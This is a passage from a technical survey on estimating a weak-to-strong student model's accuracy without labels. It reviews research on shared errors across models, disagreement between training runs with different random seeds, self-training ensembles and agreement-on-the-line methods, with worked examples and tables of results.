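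Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* why a lower error correlation may bring little benefit. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim, using 15 open models from five families. In one version, they read each model's verdict from its internal activations with a simple classifier called a linear probe. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. About half of this joint rate came from the product of the two models' individual error rates, which family does not directly affect. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, but their errors were at least as correlated.

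Gorbett and colleagues also tried using an estimator based on Dawid and Skene's method as an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. On film reviews, the estimate was below the true rate for most pairs of models because the models shared errors that the method assumes they do not.

Models' errors in numerical predictions are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models' errors in estimating rough quantities had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. These figures reflect the size and direction of errors, so they are not directly comparable with φ.

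### Similarity before training and the gain from it

Goel and colleagues studied similarity in weak-to-strong training itself. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, and its maximum is 1. In the three-model example, the supervisor and student agree on 75% of inputs instead of the 64% expected from independent errors, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.31. The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as similar. Observed agreement can be measured without labels, but CAPA still needs them to calculate expected agreement,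 which depends on the models' accuracies or the probabilities they give to correct answers.

The experiment used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they learned from supervisors with 79.2% accuracy. Students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisor before training (correlation −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models). A student has more to learn from a supervisor with different knowledge, but much of the −0.85 correlation reflects the two models' initial accuracy. Misfit theory, which a later section covers, instead uses the differences between student and supervisor after training.

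Goel and colleagues also found that the trained students were right on 71.9% of the inputs that the supervisor got wrong but the strong-ceiling model got right. The tasks had two classes, so the students repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. They probably repeated its mistakes more often on inputs that the ceiling model also got wrong, because those inputs are hard even for a large model trained on ground truth.

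### What students copy from their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured student–supervisor agreement separately on correct and incorrect weak labels. Larger students agreed with their supervisor less than smaller students did, especially on incorrect labels. This surprised the team, since larger models have more capacity to imitate. The team suggests that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited training data. Adding a loss term that reinforces a student's confident predictions reduced agreement further, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes.

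For two classes, the agreement identity relates these observations to shared errors. Agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy exactly when more than half of the student's errors are also the supervisor's errors. This often happened after plain fine-tuning. Agreement is lower than the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats less than half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings where the confidence term worked best. Both conditions can hold at once, for example when agreement is 75%, the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the student's is 85%.

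How much a student copies its supervisor's errors also depends on whether they follow a pattern it can learn. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features while the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every prediction of the supervisor. Students improved little on these supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. In another version, they made weak labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. These errors had no pattern to learn, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a learnable supervisor's labels, the student removed most of the random errors but kept the learnable ones, and was about as accurate as the original supervisor.

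They then fine-tuned full language models on sets of weak labels with identical accuracy but different kinds of error, and PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned the errors quickly when all the wrong labels were on the longest inputs, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. In the most extreme test, the team made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

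Agreement methods would work when the label errors are random, because the student's mistakes are then unrelated to the flipped labels. But Burns and colleagues point out that random errors are very unlike those of human supervisors. People make systematic mistakes, which a student can learn.

### Which dependence matters for an estimate

The most obvious dependence is between the student and the supervisor. It does not harm the estimate if the supervisor's accuracy is known and the estimate uses only how often each agrees with an outside model, as in the previous section.

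Dependence between students of the same supervisor is more damaging, because their agreement reflects how closely they follow the weak labels. Li and Cai prove a related result for numerical predictions. Differences between supervisors' predictions reveal how their errors vary around the average error, but not the average error itself, because an error they all share leaves every difference unchanged.

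The outside model's errors have to be independent of both the student's and the supervisor's. The table shows the three-model example with the lowest, average and highest correlations from Kohli's panel. In this example, the student's true accuracy is 85%, the outside model's is 80%, and the supervisor's is known to be 70%.

| Error correlation of outside model and supervisor | Error correlation of outside model and student | Student's estimated accuracy |
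|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.161 | 0.161 | 79% |
| 0.391 | 0.391 | 74% |
| 0.161 | 0.603 | 93% |
| 0.603 | 0.161 | 65% |

If the outside model's errors are equally correlated with the student's and the supervisor's, the estimate is too low, because shared errors raise the outside model's agreement with the weaker supervisor by a larger proportion than its agreement with the student. If its errors are much more correlated with the student's, the estimate is too high. This seems more likely when the student and the outside model are both highly capable, since accurate models tend to share more errors.

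The correlations in weak-to-strong training may differ from those in Kohli's panel, so the table illustrates the size of the problem rather than predicting it. But even with errors only as correlated as those of the least correlated pair of judges, the estimate would be six points off. That error is too large for deciding whether to deploy a student, and it could also reverse the ranking of two training methods if one makes the student's errors more like the outside model's.

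Coming from a different developer is weak evidence that a model will make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose an outside model without labels. They compressed pairs of models' replies to open-ended prompts to measure how much structure the texts shared, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Among 38 models, pairs that shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, but the average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The measure could help rule out a poor choice of outside model, but the relationship is too weak to establish that a model's errors are independent.

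In the forecasting comparison, people's errors are less correlated than models' errors, which may be a reason to use people instead. But weak-to-strong training represents a situation in which people are the supervisor, and a second group of people may well share the first group's mistakes, especially on work that neither group can judge.

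## Disagreement between students trained with different random seeds

An outside model with independent errors is hard to find, so it would be convenient to estimate a student's accuracy using only retrained copies of it. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so two training runs with different seeds produce slightly different students. Seed-disagreement methods measure how often the two students give different answers to the same unlabeled inputs, and use that rate as an estimate of their error rate.

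For many image classifiers, the rate at which two students disagree is close to their error rate, though it is not obvious why. If two students are each wrong on 10% of inputs in a two-class task, they would never disagree if they made identical mistakes, and they would disagree on 20% of inputs if they never made a mistake on the same one.

### Training the same image classifier twice

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of identical models on separate sets of labeled examples until each model fit all its training labels. On new inputs of the same kind, the two models agreed with each other about as often as each was correct. This held for image-recognition networks, for kernel methods and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, including models with high error rates.

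Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the second set of labeled examples was unnecessary. They trained both copies on the same data and changed only the random choices. Most of their experiments used a ResNet18 network and three standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (images of house numbers). They varied the network's width, learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and whether they added altered copies of the images to the training data. For each combination of settings, they trained two copies and compared their disagreement on test images with their test error.

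When two networks learned from the same examples, their error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate, so their mistakes overlapped less than one might expect. When they had separate training data, the error rate was between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate. The table gives averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 images.

| Dataset | Difference between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
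|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training data and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Starting weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Order of the data only | 67.9% | 58.8% |

When the networks shared training data, accuracy estimates based on disagreement were about three points too high on CIFAR-10 and about nine points too high on CIFAR-100.

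Ranking the networks by disagreement also gave roughly the same order as ranking them by test error. Jiang and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variation in test error explained by a linear fit, and with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Both were generally above 0.85. But these figures pool networks trained with and without augmented images, and much of the correlation may come from the difference between those groups. Within one group, when only the order of the data differed between runs, R² fell to about 0.73 and tau to about 0.6. With different starting weights, R² was about 0.9 and tau was between 0.65 and 0.77. A tau of 0.6 means that disagreement ordered about 80% of pairs of configurations correctly.

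Disagreement between a single pair of runs gives a rough estimate of test error. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, one pair's disagreement differed from test error by an average of 11% in relative terms, and averaging over four pairs reduced this to 3.4%. The extra pairs barely improved the correlation between disagreement and error, so they would help more in judging whether a student is accurate enough than in choosing between students.

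### Why calibration makes disagreement equal to error

Jiang and colleagues call the match between the two rates the generalization disagreement equality, and they prove that it holds on average if the runs taken together are calibrated. Let p_k(x) be the fraction of all possible runs that choose class k for input x. Two runs picked at random both choose class k with probability p_k(x)², so

expected disagreement = E[1 − Σ p_k(x)²]

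where the sum is over the classes and E is the average over inputs. If y is the correct class for x, a run picked at random is right with probability p_y(x), so

expected error = E[1 − p_y(x)]

The two are equal if p_y and Σ p_k² have the same average. We can write p_y as a sum over all classes, in which each p_k is multiplied by 1 if class k is correct and by 0 if it is not. Calibration means that a class chosen by a fraction q of the runs is correct a fraction q of the time. If the runs are calibrated in this sense, we can replace the 1 or 0 with p_k on average, which turns the sum into Σ p_k².

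For example, among product reviews that 80% of the runs call favourable, two runs disagree on an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the runs are calibrated, 80% of these reviews really are favourable. A run is then wrong on average about 20% of the reviews it calls favourable and 80% of those it calls unfavourable, so its average error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, the same as the disagreement rate.

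The proof works for any kind of model and any source of randomness. It also works for data unlike the training data, if the runs are calibrated on that data. Jiang and colleagues show that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a certain measure of calibration error, but this limit is loose. For CIFAR-100 networks with different starting weights, the limit was 38 points, while the actual gap was less than 9.

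Nakkiran and Bansal found that many inputs had more disagreement than error and many others had more error than disagreement. The two rates are equal only because these differences cancel out over the whole dataset. Disagreement can therefore be a good estimate of a student's overall error rate without being a good guide to which of its answers are wrong. Because of these differences, Nakkiran and Bansal rejected a simpler explanation for the equality, that inputs are either easy, so that every run gets them right, or so hard that every run guesses at random. Under that explanation, a run would match the correct answer on a hard input exactly as often as it matched another run.

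### Checking calibration without labels

To test networks on unfamiliar data, Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They took networks pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned pairs of them on one type of picture and tested them on all four. Only the final layer's starting values, the order of the data and the random alterations to the images differed between the two copies. This setup resembles weak-to-strong training more closely than their main experiments do, because both copies start from the same pretrained weights.

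The disagreement rate approximately equaled the error rate for most combinations of training and test data, even though one might expect such similar networks to disagree very little. For example, networks trained on cartoons and tested on artworks had an error rate of 25.6% and a disagreement rate of 25.3%. In the exceptions, the two rates differed greatly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
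|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | Artworks | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

Judging by their disagreement rate, networks trained on photographs appeared to be 79% accurate on cartoons, but they were right only a third of the time. This failure could not have been detected from the disagreement rate, which was lower than for networks trained on cartoons and tested on artworks, even though those networks made far fewer mistakes.

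Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that using the theorem to estimate accuracy is circular. The theorem requires the runs to be calibrated on the data being evaluated, and checking this requires labels that could be used to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this point and added it to the final version of their paper, though they suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption on data like the training data.

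Kirsch and Gal's experiments give some reason for doubt even there. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured calibration on groups of test images, gradually adding images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration worsened steadily, both on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on a second dataset that adds pictures from another source, and it was worse overall on the second dataset. The theorem is therefore least reliable on the inputs where the networks disagree most, which contribute most to the estimate.

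This objection counts more against the explanation than against the observation. In the same experiments, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal conclude that calibration does not explain this pattern. The pattern holds across different groups of images given to one set of networks, so it does not establish that disagreement would rank different students correctly.

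Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof that makes it clearer what disagreement measures. If we treat the fractions p_k as the runs' collective class probabilities, the expected disagreement is the error rate that those probabilities predict. The same reasoning applies to a single model that outputs probabilities. Seed disagreement is therefore a kind of confidence estimate, and it is too optimistic when the runs all make the same mistake.

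### Self-training ensembles

If a model repeats exactly half of another model's errors, the agreement identity implies that the rate at which the two agree equals the first model's accuracy, even if neither is calibrated. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, by Jiefeng Chen and colleagues, extends this condition to a model's average agreement with a set of other models, called check models.

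When the check models are further runs of the same student, all the models have about the same error rate, so the condition is that two runs share half of their errors. If each run is wrong on 15% of inputs, this requires an error correlation (φ) of 0.41. The correlation averaged 0.39 among Kohli's nine language-model judges, although most pairs came from different developers and the judges chose among three options. Two runs that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same weak labels probably share more errors than that, in which case disagreement would make the student look too accurate.

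Jiefeng Chen and colleagues therefore designed a method that encourages the check models to disagree with the tested model where it is wrong. The check models first learn from the same labeled data as the tested model. When their majority vote on a test input differs from the tested model's answer, the method marks that input as a probable error. It then fine-tunes the check models, using their majority votes on the marked inputs as additional training labels with a low weight. After five rounds of marking and fine-tuning, the estimated accuracy is the share of test inputs left unmarked.

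The additional labels are meant to keep the check models from agreeing with the tested model on inputs the method has already marked, and they do not have to be correct to do this. Correct labels also make the check models more accurate, which helps them find further errors.

The paper proves that the estimate is close to the true accuracy under three conditions. The check models have to be right on nearly all inputs that the tested model gets right. They have to keep disagreeing with it on marked inputs. On the tested model's remaining errors, they have to either be right or disagree with one another.

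The team tested two versions on 59 combinations of training and test data, including digits from different sources, corrupted photographs, wildlife-camera pictures and product reviews. One version trains check models from different starting weights. The other trains a model to represent the training and test data similarly, and uses copies saved at different points in training as check models. When the tested model was a standard network, the second version's estimates were off by an average of 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on which of the five groups of tasks was tested, compared with 1.5 to 16.4 points for the first version.

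On the wildlife pictures, the version with different starting weights was off by 1.5 points, compared with 38.8 points for the tested model's average confidence. It was also more accurate than the other version, which matches the representations of the training and test data. The mix of species differed between the two datasets, so matching their representations could align the wrong classes. Choosing the right version therefore requires some prior knowledge of the data.

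In these experiments, the tested models made mistakes because the test data differed from the training data. A weak-to-strong student also makes mistakes because its training labels are wrong. Check models trained on the same weak labels are likely to repeat a mistake that the student learned from its supervisor, which breaks the third condition. More rounds would not help much, because the method never marks an answer that all the check models share.

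### Disagreement after training on weak labels

Nakkiran and Bansal showed that a network can reproduce mistakes in its training labels. They randomly relabeled 30% of the cats in the CIFAR-10 training data as objects, then trained a network to classify images as animals or objects until it fit every label, including the wrong ones. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, but its results on other animals were largely unaffected, even though the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

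Suppose that several runs each mistake a random 30% of cats for objects. Two of them would disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cats, so disagreement would overstate their error rate of 30%. Now suppose instead that the supervisor calls a cat an object whenever the photograph was taken indoors. If 30% of the photographs were taken indoors and every run learns this pattern, the runs will never disagree about a cat. An error estimate based on disagreement would then be zero, even though their error rate is still 30%.

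In both cases, disagreement accurately measures how often a run's predictions differ from the labels the supervisor would give to new images. They differ 42% of the time with random mistakes and never with the learned pattern. The proof of the equality still applies with weak labels in place of correct answers, because the runs are calibrated to the weak labels. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) similarly argues that a network trained on noisy labels makes predictions with the same distribution as those labels.

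Real weak-to-strong students fall somewhere between these cases and a student that ignores the supervisor's mistakes. They do not reproduce every weak label, and Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks reproduced less label noise when training stopped early. But Burns and colleagues found that students removed most random errors and kept the learnable ones, so every run may well share the mistakes that remain.

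For two classes, a short formula gives the effect of each input on the estimate. Let p now be the fraction of runs that are right on an input. The chance that a run is wrong is 1 − p, and the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over inputs gives

error − disagreement = E[(1 − p)(1 − 2p)]

An input contributes nothing to the gap if every run gets it right or if exactly half do. If more than half of the runs are right, but not all, the contribution is negative, with a minimum of −1/8 when three quarters are right (p = 0.75). If more than half are wrong, the contribution is positive, and it reaches 1 when every run is wrong. It therefore takes at least eight inputs that most runs get right to offset one that they all get wrong.

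This imbalance can reverse the ranking of two students. In the following example, Student A has learned more of the supervisor's mistakes than Student B, and Student B's runs disagree with each other more often than Student A's.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that every run gets wrong | 10% | 4% |
| Inputs that a quarter of the runs get wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Inputs that every run gets right | 70% | 56% |
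| True accuracy | 85% | 86% |
| Disagreement between two runs | 7.5% | 15% |
| Accuracy estimated from disagreement | 92.5% | 85% |

Student B is one point more accurate but appears 7.5 points less accurate when accuracy is estimated from seed disagreement. A researcher who used these estimates to choose a training method would pick the one that copies more of the supervisor's mistakes. The estimate for Student B is only one point too low, so an estimator that works well for one training method can be badly wrong for another.

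Training more runs would not correct this. With enough runs, we could measure exactly how their answers split on each input, but a 75% to 25% split looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong. Training each run on a different part of the weakly labeled data would not help either, since the supervisor's systematic mistakes would appear in every part. Labels from several supervisors might help, but only with mistakes that the supervisors do not share.

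Disagreement between networks might be more useful for grading the weak labels themselves. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) uses it to find mislabeled training examples and estimate how many there are. With weak labels, the estimated number of mislabeled examples would give an estimate of the supervisor's error rate, which the three-model method needs to correct for errors that the student and supervisor share. The estimates were good when the researchers added wrong labels artificially, especially when they spread them evenly across the classes. Estimation was harder on datasets with real labeling mistakes, which are more like a supervisor's mistakes.

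The experiments of Jiang and colleagues do not show how well seed disagreement works for weak-to-strong students. They trained image classifiers on ground truth, and each task had at least seven classes, so two runs could disagree even when both were wrong, which cannot happen on the two-class language tasks of Burns and colleagues. A direct test would be to fine-tune each student several times on the same weak labels and compare the disagreement between runs with their true error, for several supervisors and training methods. Researchers could also use the ground truth to count the inputs that every run gets wrong, since these distort the estimate most.

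## Predicting accuracy on new data from a line fitted to agreement

Seed disagreement makes a student look too accurate when its training runs share mistakes, and the unlabeled data can't show by how much. Line-fitting methods try to correct for this with a second, familiar dataset that has trustworthy labels and usually resembles the models' training data. The new data differs from the familiar data and has no labels. The methods measure how much agreement between models changes from the familiar data to the new data, and use that to predict the change in accuracy.

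### Accuracies that fall on a line

The approach grew out of a finding about accuracy alone. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar and new data. The new data included photographs of the same objects from another source, satellite images from later years and wildlife pictures from other cameras. Most models did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. When the team plotted one accuracy against the other, both modern neural networks and much older methods such as logistic regression fell close to a single line.

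The line is straighter after a probit transform. This replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With slope a and intercept b, the line is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on three other collections of similar photographs, the line explained more than 99% of the variation (R² above 0.99). For satellite images, R² was 0.98. Changing a model's hyperparameters, the size of its training set or the length of training only moved it along the line.

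The pattern has exceptions. On wildlife pictures, models pretrained on a large image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On slides of breast tissue, there was no useful line. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

### From agreement to accuracy

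Fitting this line requires labels for the new data, which are missing. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when the accuracies of neural networks fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies do not fall on a line, neither do the agreement rates. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so anyone with several models can fit the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line.

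The simpler of their two algorithms, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Take several models and measure the accuracy of each on labeled familiar data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the familiar data and on the new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreement rates and fit a line through the pairs to get a and b.
4. Check how closely the pairs follow the line, and abandon the method if the fit is poor.
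5. Put each model's familiar accuracy into the accuracy equation, using these values of a and b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.3. If a model has 90% accuracy on familiar data, the probit of that accuracy is 1.28. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 77% on the new data.

As long as the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks models in the order of their accuracy on familiar data. Agreement affects how far each estimate falls, but not the order. The method can therefore help to decide whether a student is accurate enough to deploy, but it adds nothing to a comparison of training methods.

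The second algorithm, ALine-D, can change the order because it also uses each pair's own agreement on the new data. For models i and j, it sets

average probit accuracy on new data = probit agreement on new data + a·(average probit accuracy on familiar data − probit agreement on familiar data)

Each pair of models gives one equation, and each model's accuracy on the new data is one unknown. Three models form three pairs, which give just enough equations to solve for the three accuracies. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the algorithm finds the accuracies that best fit the equations.

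### How much shared error the method can tolerate

Unlike the three-model formula, line fitting does not require independent errors. It can still work when models agree more often than they are right, provided that the excess changes in step with accuracy between the two datasets.

For a pair of equally accurate models, let c be the amount by which the probit of their agreement exceeds the probit of their accuracy on familiar data, and let c′ be the same excess on new data. If neither c nor c′ varies between pairs, substituting them into the accuracy equation gives an agreement line with slope a and intercept b + c′ − a·c. The agreement line matches the accuracy line only if c′ = a·c.

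For example, suppose two models are each 90% accurate on familiar data and agree on 92% of it, so c is 0.12. With a slope of 0.8, c′ has to be 0.10, so the models should agree on about 80% of the new data. If they share additional mistakes there and agree on 85%, and other pairs have the same excess, the fitted intercept is 0.21 too high and the estimated accuracy is 83% instead of 77%.

The check in step 4 would not detect this error, because raising every point by the same amount leaves the fit just as good. Theory suggests that such a shift can happen. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) found conditions in a simplified model under which the lines for error and disagreement have the same slope but can have different intercepts.

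### Fine-tuned language and image models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained from scratch, often for hundreds of passes through the data. Weak-to-strong students start from a pretrained model and are trained for much less time, so different runs may remain too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method still works in this case.

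They fine-tuned the same pretrained model many times, varying one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights of the final layer (the head), the order of the training data, or which random 10% of the data the model was trained on. They also varied the length of training to get models with a range of accuracies. The language models were GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, which are small by current standards. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true score of 70% is seven percentage points.

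| New data | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI) | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two sources, models agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, although their accuracy had fallen, so c′ was too large. The result is surprising because in the earlier experiments with image classifiers, separate training data made two runs differ more than separate starting weights did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning and the change of dataset may explain the difference, but they have no theory of why the head matters so much.

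The approach also worked with models fine-tuned from different pretrained models. Fine-tuned OPT, GPT and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters all lay close to one accuracy line, with a matching agreement line. The next table compares the two algorithms with two other methods. One uses agreement on the new data directly as the estimate, as seed-disagreement methods do. The other counts the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold (explained in the next section). For the image datasets, all the models were simple classifiers on top of one pretrained image model.

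| New data | ALine-D | ALine-S | Agreement alone | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.6% | 3.5% | 26.6% | 19.1% |
| Questions about new Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 6.6% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI) | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Product pictures (OfficeHome) | 14.6% | 11.8% | 39.9% | 84.2% |
| Recollected ImageNet photographs | 8.4% | 8.4% | 22.2% | 3.0% |
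| Satellite images | 14.3% | 7.3% | 141.3% | 12.2% |

The line greatly improves on raw agreement for question answering and images. It makes almost no difference on SNLI, the only classification task in the table that uses language models, where raw agreement was already accurate. Thresholded confidence did better than the line on two of the six datasets. These results also favor the method, because Saxena and colleagues left out datasets where the R² of the agreement line was 0.95 or lower. The rule is fair because it needs no labels, but it means the method gives no estimate for some datasets.

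The shared line could save a lot of computation, because researchers could fit it with small models and apply it to a large student. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) offers some further support for this. It examined how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, and found that the relationship depended mainly on the pretraining data, while the model's size and architecture had little effect. A supervisor and student pretrained on similar data might therefore share a line, if training on weak labels does not move the student off it.

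The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and tests of it on larger language models are hard to find among recent benchmarks. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 12 label-free estimators, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but left out those that need several models because they considered building them impractical.

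### When models learn the same shortcut

The most serious failures occur when models rely on a shortcut, meaning a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Accuracy on the Curve* with pictures of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. A model can do well on such data by recognising the setting, but it will then get outdoor cats and indoor dogs wrong.

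For each of six datasets, the team trained 500 models on data in which a majority group, such as indoor cats and outdoor dogs, typically made up 90% of the examples. They tested the models on data split evenly between the majority and the minority. In the three datasets with a shortcut, the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was curved, even after a probit transform. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Strengthening the shortcut while keeping the amount of training data the same made the curve more pronounced.

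Agreement also followed a curve, but it lay above the accuracy curve, so fitting a curve instead of a straight line would still give estimates that are too high. Liang and colleagues think agreement is higher because models of different quality learn the same shortcut and so make the same mistakes. In the three datasets without a shortcut, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures in a much broader test of ten estimators on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It scored each estimator on how well it ranked the models by accuracy on the new data, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. The agreement method scored above 0.7 on 20 datasets, the most of any estimator, including the only two text datasets, ratings of Amazon reviews (0.81) and toxic comments (0.82).

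On the other nine datasets, its results were mediocre at best. The correlation was −0.64 on the tissue slides and −0.53 on chest X-rays of women who were ill, so the models the method rated higher tended to be less accurate. The correlation was only 0.16 on photographs of blond men. Most blond people in the training data for that task were women, and models often predicted with high confidence that a blond man was not blond.

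A weak supervisor can teach a student this kind of shortcut even when the inputs contain none. For example, if a human supervisor prefers long answers, length predicts the weak label better than it predicts quality. Students that learn this preference will agree about long, bad answers, even if they start from different random heads.

### When models memorise wrong labels

Random mistakes in the training labels can reverse the line's slope. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the right answer. When they corrupted the labels at random with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they fit every label, networks that were more accurate on familiar images were less accurate on new ones. With clean labels, the slope was positive despite the shortcut.

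The explanation is that features relevant to the true class can't help a network fit a random wrong label, so it has to use irrelevant details, which may change in the new data. In a simulation with noisy labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data, because the network had more wrong labels to memorise.

This will probably be less severe for weak-to-strong students, since the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments removed most random errors from their labels. In the satellite experiment, networks that did not fit every label, for example because training stopped early, still had a positive slope, though the relationship was weaker than with clean labels. The mistakes a student does learn from its supervisor are more likely to be systematic, and so more like the shortcuts that Liang and colleagues studied.

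### Replacing true accuracy with agreement on weak labels

Line fitting can't estimate a student's accuracy without any ground truth, because it needs the student's true accuracy on the familiar data. The student's agreement with weak labels is a poor substitute, as the following example shows. Take the same line as before, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, and a supervisor that is 80% accurate on a two-class task. Student A corrects many of the supervisor's mistakes, and Student B closely imitates the supervisor.

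| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with weak labels on familiar data | 80% | 95% |
| True accuracy on familiar data | 90% | 82% |
| Predicted accuracy on new data, from true accuracy | 77% | 67% |
| Predicted accuracy on new data, from agreement with weak labels | 65% | 85% |

With true accuracies, the line correctly puts Student A ten points ahead, but with weak labels it puts Student B twenty points ahead. The line is exactly right in this example, so better measurements of agreement between students would not help.

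### Easy tasks as the familiar data

A more promising approach is to use easy tasks as the familiar data and hard tasks as the new data. People can often check the answers to easy tasks, such as whether a short program works, even when they can't check a program of a million lines. The method would then use ground truth only where people have it.

This works only if students with the same accuracy on easy tasks have similar accuracy on hard ones. Weak supervision makes that doubtful. Suppose a supervisor is right on 97% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones. A student that copies it perfectly will have the same two accuracies. Another student might also get 97% on easy tasks but correct enough of the supervisor's mistakes to get 85% on hard ones. ALine-S would give both students the same estimate, because the supervisor makes so few mistakes on easy tasks that copying them barely changes a student's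 accuracy there. The tissue slides are a real case of models that perform similarly on familiar data but very differently on new data.

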